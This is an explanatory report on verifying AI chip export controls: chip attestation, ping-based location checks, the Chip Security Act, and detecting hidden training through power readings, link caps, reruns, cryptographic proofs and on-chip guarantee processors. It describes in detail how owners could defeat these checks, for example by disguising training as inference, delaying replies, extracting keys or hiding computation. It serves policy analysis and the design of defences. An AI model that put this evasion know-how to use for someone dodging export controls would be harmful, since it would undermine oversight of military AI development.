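In one scenario, Rhodium Group considers a deal that would steer Chinese customers to large American cloud companies. This would put the customer records within reach of American courts, so investigators would no longer need a foreign government's permission to see them. A Chinese customer could still give a false reason for its training run, but the government could compel the provider to produce its logs when other evidence cast doubt on that reason.

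## Chips that prove their identity and location

Customer files and invoices are only as reliable as the company that keeps them. Many recent AI chips can supply evidence that is harder to fake by identifying themselves with a cryptographic signature, a process called attestation. A server at a known place can also estimate how far away a chip is by timing its replies. This is the basis of location verification, and Congress is considering a bill that could require exporters to use location verification.

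### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the secret key but cannot forge one.
2. Whoever wants to check the chip sends it a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result. A recording of an old reply would fail, because it would contain the wrong number.
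4. The checker compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. If it matches, the reply came from a genuine chip, and the checker knows which one.
5. The chip also signs a measurement of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The measurement is a short code calculated from the firmware, and it changes if anyone alters the firmware. The checker compares it with the code for the official version.

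*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares this to how mobile phone networks check a phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones. The study set out much of the case for tracking chips.

Nvidia's recent data center chips support all five steps. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes an identity fused into the hardware and signed measurements of the firmware and configuration. Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine. A customer who rents H200s in this mode can run the check without Nvidia's help.

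Less public evidence exists for AMD's chips than for Nvidia's. AMD's server processors have offered attestation for years, but the best-known demonstrations with AI chips used Nvidia's. Avellar and Grunewald expect that AMD, like Nvidia, could issue the firmware update that location checks would require.

Most AI chips cannot exchange messages with a distant server on their own, so an ordinary processor in the same machine has to pass the messages along. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that this processor must not be able to copy the AI chip's key, because it could then answer for a chip that was somewhere else.

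The firmware measurement does not show which program a chip is running, because firmware manages the chip's memory, power and security and stays the same whatever the owner runs. The example firm's chips would report the same official firmware whether they were ranking running shoes or training the military institute's model. Attesting to a particular training run would require much more than a firmware measurement.

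### From delay to distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so the greatest possible distance between them is:

distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore places the chip within about 100 km of the server. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, the chip would have to be within 150 km. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its reply makes it look 100 km farther away.

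Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and servers in three other cities time its replies:

| Server | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Shortest round trip | Farthest the chip could be, by fiber | Farthest at light speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penang | 290 km | 3.8 ms | 380 km | 570 km |
| Singapore | 310 km | 3.9 ms | 390 km | 585 km |
| Kuantan | 200 km | 2.4 ms | 240 km | 360 km |

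Each reply places the chip inside a circle around the server. The circles around Penang and Singapore overlap in a band across central Malaysia that also touches the coast of Sumatra, so the chip could still be in Indonesia. The circle around Kuantan does not reach Sumatra, which rules Indonesia out. Under the more cautious vacuum figures, the chip could be in parts of Indonesia or Thailand, but it would still be more than 1,000 km from China.

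Real cables take detours and routers add delays, so the fiber formula usually overstates the distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance as one of the main technical difficulties. Under the design note's solution, the servers would first time signals to each other. Because the true distances between the servers are known, these timings show how far a signal normally travels in a given time. Each server would then time the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep the shortest result.

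This calibration gives a smaller search area, but it is valid only if the chip's connection is no faster than usual. An owner with an unusually direct connection could make the chip look closer than it is. The physical limit does not have this weakness, so an investigator should rely on it when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented chips. To locate a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they used 169 measuring devices from RIPE Atlas, a public network. The quickest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of one device. Combining the results placed it within 44 km of the data center where the provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

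The number of nearby servers made a large difference to accuracy. An older V100 chip had no measuring device so close to it, and the measurements placed it only to within 270 km. In another test, on a machine in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik as the location.

These tests are good evidence that timing can distinguish between distant countries when the owner cooperates. But the devices timed the machine that contained the chip, and the researchers identified the chip separately. A system for enforcing export controls would have to link the timing more closely to the chip's identity.

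### Nvidia's software and the cost of a tracking system

Researchers have already built what Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary version of location verification for Nvidia's H100. The demonstration used Google Cloud servers, according to *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Operators of a tracking system might therefore be able to rent much of their equipment.

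Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The software estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to introduce the location feature on Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200.

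The software is optional, which suits a company that wants to track its own equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia declined to say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 machines at about $25,000 each. Even the upper figure is less than 3% of the Trump administration's fiscal 2027 budget request for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The 2024 IAPS study estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. None of these figures appears to include the staff who would investigate suspicious results.

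*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial." It compares five kinds of location check on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals (pings) met all four criteria.

Jacob Feldgoise and his fellow researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings did in any scenario. The result depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody has run a national system of either kind for AI chips.

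The CSET researchers consider having owners mail chips in for inspection insufficiently secure, and are more critical of it than Avellar and Grunewald are. They prefer pings to the alternatives but think the weaknesses of pings have received too little attention.

### What pings can miss

A chip cannot respond to a ping until someone installs it, switches it on and connects it to a network. Smugglers often divert chips before then. A ping system could not have detected the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 if they were still in their boxes.

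American officials have also hidden physical trackers in some server shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). These trackers can follow a box, but they are practical only for selected shipments.

An owner can also leave a chip disconnected after installing it. Some data centers stay off the internet for legitimate security reasons, and a military one probably would too. Other chips will not respond because they have broken down. A missing response is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a violation.

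Delaying a reply makes the circle around each server larger. An owner could not make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia just by slowing its replies, but the servers might no longer be able to show that it was in China. Alpay and Alpay point out that a slow reply does not show that a chip is far away, although a quick one is evidence that it is nearby. However, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that deliberate delays could produce an area covering much of the globe, which would itself look suspicious.

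A more serious trick is to have a machine in an approved country answer for a chip that is somewhere else. If that machine has to relay each challenge to the real chip, the extra delay reveals the trick. But a machine with a copy of the chip's secret key can answer at once, so the method depends on keeping the key inside the chip.

James Petrie, a computer security specialist, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and that removing it would take highly specialized tools. But the owner physically holds the chip for years, and a government may have such tools. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider the risk of key removal serious enough to propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences rather than by a key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

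Alpay and Alpay also used a physical fingerprint, based on how long different parts of a chip take to read its memory. It was stable during six hours of heavy use and separated two chips perfectly, but the chips were different models. Telling apart thousands of H200s would be much harder, although earlier research had some success with chips of the same model.

The servers also have to be trustworthy, because someone who controlled one could report false times. A mistake can have the same effect. One of the 169 devices in the B200 test gave a physically impossible result, which the researchers attributed to an error in its registered location. They could discard it because the other 168 agreed. The CSET researchers recommend that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers, since a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest in reporting its own customers.

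The method is still useful despite these weaknesses. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Having to extract keys or build special network connections for every shipment raises a smuggler's costs and chances of being caught, but a government that wants a few hundred chips for its armed forces may accept the added cost and risk.

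### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central provision of that version. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern." The department would have one year after the bill becomes law to impose this requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

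The bill does not require a device in the chip, although its name suggests one. Inspections of the buyer's site, statements from companies and pings could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman reads the bill as letting Commerce choose the method, while Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a conservative think tank's case for the bill, says that companies would choose and Commerce could add other methods.

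If Commerce accepted occasional audits, the law might add little to the end-use checks BIS already makes. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice.

The Senate bill would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A ping would not reveal military use, but this duty could apply if an exporter learned of it from an employee or a news report.

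In early December 2026, the act was still one of three pending chip security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including a group of measures on chip sales to China in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support made it more likely that the defense bill would include chip measures, but their final wording was still undecided.

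### Back doors and remote shutdown

The semiconductor industry has two main objections to the act: that the technology may not work and that customers will not trust it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill who has designed computer chips, recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

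Foster's account is secondhand, but the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software support him on the basic technology. The association's objection is stronger if "untested" refers to a worldwide system that must cover many thousands of chips and withstand governments trying to defeat it. Tech Policy Press similarly argued in May 2025 that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers, often in complicated facilities.

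The objection about trust is that the government might use its access to the chips for other purposes. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Some critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a US government plan from the 1990s that would have let officials read encrypted communications.

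China made the same complaint about chips it was already buying. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator cited American AI experts as having revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or back doors. The regulator's statement is poor evidence that they did, because it relied on claims it attributed to unnamed experts.

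The suspicion had some basis, however. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The design note suggests that chips could eventually slow down or stop working after failing a location check. The IAPS study also discusses disabling chips in forbidden places, though as a separate future feature.

Supporters reply that a ping reveals a chip's identity and rough location without giving access to the owner's data or programs, and that a ping system could work without any means of disabling the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a document from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

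That overstates the wording the group quotes, under which nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) The clause is evidence against the claim that Congress is ordering Nvidia to install a kill switch, but it does not ban kill switches, so it would not assure a Chinese buyer that nobody will ever install one.

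Foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei, although its chips remain behind Nvidia's. But tracking could also increase Nvidia's sales if it led American officials to approve exports to countries where they now fear smuggling.

A technical compromise might reduce the distrust. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival countries could design the security parts together or examine each other's designs. Alternatively, each side could supply its own security processor, and the system would lock if the two disagreed. A back door in only one processor would then be of little use. These ideas are for future international agreements, and people who object to remote shutdown would have to be persuaded to accept the locking feature.

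### A firm whose chips never move

Pings would give the example firm's supplier a better inventory than an inspector could get by sampling serial numbers. The supplier could challenge all 10,000 chips every day, and if the firm sold even one eight-chip server, its chips would stop responding or respond from a different location. About 45 chips might fail in a typical year, so a few missing responses would be normal, but the supplier would know exactly which chips to ask about.

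Pings would be less useful if the firm lent chips to the military institute across town. The B200 test was precise to 44 km, and a circle with that radius covers about as much ground as the municipality of Shanghai. Moving a chip 20 km would change a ping's round-trip time by about 0.2 milliseconds. The supplier might notice such a change, but a new network route could also cause it.

Results inside China would probably be worse than in that test. According to the design note, the country's internet filtering and network layout may cause longer or less predictable delays. The note describes this as a minor problem because the aim is to show that chips have not left approved countries such as Malaysia. But the United States now licenses some sales to China itself, and for those the supplier needs to locate chips precisely within the country. That would require trusted servers near the buyer,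 where Chinese authorities could interfere with them.

Even a perfect system would not expose the example firm, because the firm never moves a chip. The 1,000 chips that train the institute's model would produce the same valid signatures as the other 9,000. The Chip Security Act would not change this, since its test is whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, and these chips are at the address on the license.

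If every chip replied, an exporter could reasonably conclude that the firm had not resold any of them, and could then concentrate on the firm's contracts and computing records. The replies would not be evidence that the firm was using the chips for civilian purposes.

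## Checking what the chips compute

A signed reply can show which chip is at an address, but not what its owner runs on it. Workload verification tries to check what kind of computation chips have performed. Several research groups tested methods for it in 2026. Most had in mind a future international agreement to limit large training runs, so they asked whether a data center was training a model at all, or how much computing it had done. Compliance with an export license for civilian use is harder to check, because the buyer may train any number of models as long as none is for the military.

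### Reading power draw and other outside signals

The current a chip draws changes with the work it does. In each step of training, the chip runs the model on some examples (the forward pass), works out how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

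In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models not used to develop it. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which causes a short dip in the current.

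They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise to learn from. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates with a lot of inference, 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra test for the dip raised that to at least 98%.

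The auditor would own the probe, so the operator could not falsify its readings with software. But someone would have to install probes on the chips and guard them, which would probably require inspectors permanently on site. A test of one H200 also doesn't show how well the method would work on other chips.

Rahman and Tajdari avoided extra equipment by using nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including temperature, power, memory use and data traffic. Across nine chip models and 1,404 runs, they separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, which they designed after studying how the detector worked. Training spread across several chips was much harder to hide, and they detected at least 99.6% of it, partly because the chips leave a recognizable pattern when they exchange results.

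These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replace them with a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings. False alarms are also a problem. The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, which would be about 300 chips at any moment in a data center with 10,000 chips doing only inference. An auditor would therefore have to look for chips that the detector flags repeatedly.

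An auditor can instead record what the permitted work looks like and investigate anything that differs from it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 whose declared work was inference and idling. The detector used only recordings of that work, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically after about three seconds.

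The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate were typical, 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The test also used a very small model, with 168 million weights.

The main weakness is the original recording. If it leaves out some permitted work, the detector will usually raise constant false alarms, and the auditor will soon realize why. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may later miss training, with no false alarms to alert the auditor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore give inspectors temporary access to the operator's code, so that the inspectors know what they are recording.

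Probes on every chip would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead studied a single meter on a building's power supply. When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute at once and then exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Their software tracks this rhythm even when its speed changes, and needs only two meter readings a second.

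In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, an auditor checking all 288 five-minute periods in a day would expect about three false alarms. A stricter test that combined a whole day's readings had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% and still detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small experiments, that disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93%.

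The researchers had no measurements from a real data center to check their simulation against. Ordinary work that repeats on a similar schedule, including some kinds of inference, can also trigger an alarm.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

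On A100s, one schedule hid work equal to at least 41% of the chips' capacity, and the researchers could not rule out hidden work equal to 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This upper limit fell to 5.9% in the most favorable case, where the auditor could rerun the declared work and the operator accepted other restrictions.

Even 5.9% would be enough for the example firm's military project, which takes up only 4% of the data center's capacity if it uses 10% of the chips at 40% utilization.

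The firm also has little need to disguise its training, because it openly trains its own models. These detectors would help only with chips it had promised to use only for inference. An auditor could try recording each permitted training job separately, but Scher and Thiergart expect such recordings to look much the same whatever data the model handles.

### Limiting the links between chips

An auditor could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This would barely affect a chatbot, because questions and answers are short text. Training one large model across many groups requires far more traffic between them, because each group must share its proposed change to every weight.

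They estimated the difference using Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of changes takes up 810 gigabytes, and each group had to send and receive a set about every 6.2 seconds:

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second

The same group doing inference would take in about 40,000 tokens a second. Identifying one of the model's 128,000 possible tokens takes 17 bits, so the total is only 85 kilobytes per second. Scher and Thiergart assumed that better methods could cut training traffic 10,000-fold, and chose a cap that would still make such training about 100 times slower.

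| Traffic for a group of 128 chips | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB per second |
| Training with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 MB per second |
| Proposed cap | 125 KB per second |
| Inference | 85 KB per second |

Inspectors would check the cables and switches, and cameras would reveal any changes between visits. The inspectors would also have to prevent hidden radio links, perhaps by putting each group in a metal cage. Loading the Llama model through the cap would take 75 days, so a switch would have to allow full speed briefly every couple of days. The cap might also rule out generating images and video. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the method could be ready in less than two years, but there is no clear public sign that anyone has installed it.

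Distributed training weakens limits on the links between chips. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. The groups can also compress the data they send. These methods tolerate unreliable connections and become more effective as models grow, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that limits on links may offer modest benefits at first but could quickly lose their effect.

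According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion weights. Its developers compressed the traffic 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Scher and Thiergart assumed 100-fold compression, so by their arithmetic the cap would now make training about 70 times slower, rather than 100 times.

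Rahman also simulated training across many small sites. Training over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second would cost about three times as much as training in one data center. At 10 megabits, the cost rose about another 90-fold, and the proposed cap is only 1 megabit. The simulated sites had fewer chips than Scher and Thiergart's groups, and the estimates extrapolate far beyond published experiments. Still, they suggest that a very strict cap could work inside a building inspectors can enter. It would not work at sites inspectors don't know about, because their owners can buy faster connections.

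Distributed training could also make BIS's rule on linked data centers harder to apply, because two sites could exchange results over an ordinary internet connection that BIS might struggle to recognize as a link for training.

The example firm could train the institute's model without any links between groups. At the same utilization, 128 H200s would need about 234 days to do the work that 1,000 do in 30 days, and a single server could adapt an existing model. The firm would also have good reason to reject the cap for many of its other chips, because it needs fast links to train its own large models.

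### Rerunning samples of a training run

An auditor who wants to know more about a training run needs the firm's records. The developer can commit to a record of the run, and a verifier can then repeat parts of it. This idea goes back to a 2021 method called Proof-of-Learning. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific results, uses it as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into segments, each with a fixed number of steps, and saves the weights as training proceeds.
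2. The developer publishes a hash of the saved weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.
3. The verifier chooses segments at random, using a number that did not exist when the developer published the hash. The developer therefore cannot prepare only the segments that the verifier will check.
4. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the weights from the start, repeats the steps with the same data, and compares the result with the saved weights from the end.

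If the developer invented a segment or used different data, the results should not match. As with serial numbers, checking 149 randomly chosen segments would have a 95% chance of exposing a fraud that affected 2% of them. In a run with 10,000 segments, those checks would take about 1.5% of the original computation.

A rerun may not match the original exactly, even if the developer is honest. The same model with the same input can give slightly different results on different chips, and these differences can build up over a run, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes among them. Rounding the intermediate results can stop the differences from building up. Checking shorter segments should also help, and *OVIG* (2026), another system based on reruns, lets its users choose how many steps separate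 the saved states.

Saving all the weights of a large model many times takes a lot of storage. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead recorded a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every update and replayed a random selection of updates. In a test with a model of about 2 billion weights, the method lengthened training by at most 19%. Anyone with the record can also check whether the developer used a particular piece of data.

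Liu and Sharma's practical version depends on a disguised program on the developer's own computer. They assume that the developer cannot alter the program or forge its output. That assumption may be reasonable for academics who want others to trust their results, but a large technology company with government help would have far more means to do either.

### Proofs about training data

A firm may be unwilling to show its data to anyone. It could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that it had trained a model on a particular dataset without disclosing either one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that the developer carried out every step correctly on data and weights it had committed to. Software can combine these proofs into one certificate. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a way to prove a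 narrower claim, that a model's training data came from an approved source.

Auditors could also ask questions about data they cannot see. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights, and auditors later request the result of a calculation on them. For example, an auditor might supply a program that counts radar images and receive the count with a proof that it is correct.

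These proofs take an enormous amount of computing. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 70 billion would need almost two hours per update, and a run with 100,000 updates would take more than 20 years. Proving how a firm adapted an existing model is more realistic, because a developer can leave most of the weights unchanged and train only a small addition.

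A valid proof can show that the firm used a particular dataset, but someone still has to find out what the dataset contains and where it came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

### Undeclared training runs

Records and proofs cover only the runs that a firm declares. The example firm could keep perfect records of its civilian training, pass every rerun, and create no record for the institute's model. An auditor would therefore also have to account for all the chip-hours and show that too few were left for another run.

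Reruns can make this accounting more reliable. If the firm hid military work by understating the utilization of its civilian training, an auditor could rerun a segment of that training on similar chips, estimate how fast the full run should have gone and ask why the reported speed was lower. But large clusters lose more time to faults and waiting than small ones do, so the firm would have a plausible explanation.

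An auditor could also record the data going into and out of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps that log random samples of the traffic for a verifier to compare with reruns of the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture all of a cluster's traffic for later checks, so that an operator could prove it ran nothing undeclared. At the example firm, the institute's data would have to enter the cluster and the finished weights would have to leave it, and neither transfer would match a declared job.

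The gateway is still only a schematic design. Staff could bring in data on hard drives, as the Chinese engineers did in Malaysia, so inspectors would have to watch the doors as well as the cables. A verifier also can't compare encrypted traffic with a rerun without the means to decrypt it.

### Confidential computing

Cloud customers use confidential computing to keep their data from the provider, but a firm could also use it to show an auditor which programs it had run. The program runs in an isolated, encrypted area called a secure enclave, and the hardware can sign a statement about what it loaded there.

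The firm and the auditor would agree on a training program, and the auditor would calculate its hash. When the firm started the program in an enclave, the hardware would also calculate the program's hash. The program would then hash the data it read and the weights it produced, and the enclave would sign a statement containing all these hashes with a key protected by the hardware. The auditor would learn from the statement that the approved program had turned a particular dataset into a particular set of weights, without seeing either.

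Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement for testing a finished model. The developer's weights and the examiner's questions would both stay secret, and the signed codes would show that the tested model was the one the developer was using.

An enclave is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because it runs the program normally, but the auditor has to trust the hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough to resist a well-resourced government. Someone who extracted a signing key could sign false statements about any program.

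Confidential computing is the most mature of the methods that can identify a particular program, because the H200 already supports it. But using it to account for all of a firm's training is still a proposal.

The feature would have two large gaps at the example firm. A hash identifies a dataset without describing it, so the auditor would need another way to find out what the data were. The firm could also leave the feature off on the 1,000 chips that train the institute's model, which would then produce no statement.

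Confidential computing can help hide a military project. It may encrypt the traffic that network taps would sample, and it prevents a cloud provider from opening a suspicious customer's files. An auditor using both taps and enclaves would need the approved program to supply matching records or decryption keys.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An alternative proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would pair each AI chip with a second processor placed between the chip and everything it connects to. This guarantee processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data. A protective enclosure would surround both processors and disable the chip if it detected tampering.

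Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how governments could agree on rules for the guarantee processor and update them later. The processor might count operations, save copies of the chip's memory to compare with a declared job, or decide which other chips the chip can communicate with. Depending on the rules, it would either sign a report for the auditor or block the computation.

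Chips that a government had approved for civilian use might be set to run a training job only with an auditor's signature. The example firm could then train the institute's model only if an auditor approved the job. The processor would only enforce the auditor's decision, and the auditor might still have to rely on the firm's description of the job.

In April 2026, Ansari rated this kind of on-chip monitoring as needing research and development, a rating that means no working prototype exists. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have it. Researchers have not published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its input and output.

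Ansari compares FlexHEG with two other designs. Chipmakers could build about 10,000 small locks into the chip, each checking for a valid license. The locks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but no single enclosure would protect them. Chipmakers could also adapt the counters that H100s already use to record operations and data transfers. That would be the cheapest option and probably the easiest to defeat, because chipmakers designed those counters for debugging.

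*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise notes that hardware enforcement still consists mostly of policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. It explores chips that normally run AI at full speed but can slow it down on demand. Shutting down an entire chip would also disrupt other work on the same system.

Each government would have to trust that the guarantee processors contained no hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie would station inspectors at the factories and have experts examine a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. This sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but less than a 1% chance if there were only eight. Aarne and Petrie warn that a few compromised chips could be enough to break rules on adapting existing models, the kind of military work that needs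 the fewest chips.

China might reject guarantee processors because they would openly be able to block computations. China's regulator has already summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 could be shut down remotely.

### Chips already sold and trade secrets

Methods that require a new chip cannot be used on the H200s that Chinese companies already have. Most of the other methods could work with existing chips, but they differ greatly in what they would reveal about the firm's business.

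| Method | Would it work with chips already sold? | What the auditor would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe or power meter | Yes, if the auditor can attach it to the power supply | Electrical readings |
| The chip's own activity readings | Yes, but the owner could falsify them | Temperature, power, memory use and similar figures |
| Limits on links | Yes, with different network equipment | The layout of the network |
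| Reruns of training segments | Yes, with software | Code, data and weights for the chosen segments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes, with software, but they are too slow for large models | A proof of the agreed claim |
| Confidential computing | Only on chips that have the feature | Hashes and the approved program |
| FlexHEG | Possibly, with an added processor and enclosure | Whatever the agreed rules allow |

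Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and add it to existing chips. That now looks optimistic, given Ansari's assessment 17 months later. Installing it would also require opening every server, and any chips the firm left out would remain unsupervised.

Electrical readings could expose a firm's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and even its weights, so a Chinese company could reasonably object to an American probe that takes rapid readings from its power cables. A probe that took readings less often might reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, but they did not test whether this reduction would protect a firm's secrets.

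Reruns pose the greatest risk of leaks, because the verifier needs the code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart propose doing them in a data center that both sides trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order." Inspectors who had seen a firm's code might have to live on site, with limited contact with home, until their knowledge was out of date. They think that could take from a few months to a couple of years in a fast-moving industry.

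## Telling military training from civilian training

Even an inspector who could verify every detail of a training run, including the program, the data, the finished weights and the number of chip-hours, might not know whether the work was military. Sometimes the evidence of purpose is elsewhere, in a contract or a customer's files. In other cases nobody has thought of a military use yet, so no evidence of one exists.

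### A model trained on radar images with military labels

Synthetic aperture radar makes detailed images of the ground at night and through cloud. *SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that recognizes objects in these images. Five of the six researchers worked at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the real customer in the Cadence case. The paper lists airport management, disaster management, urban planning and military reconnaissance among the technology's uses.

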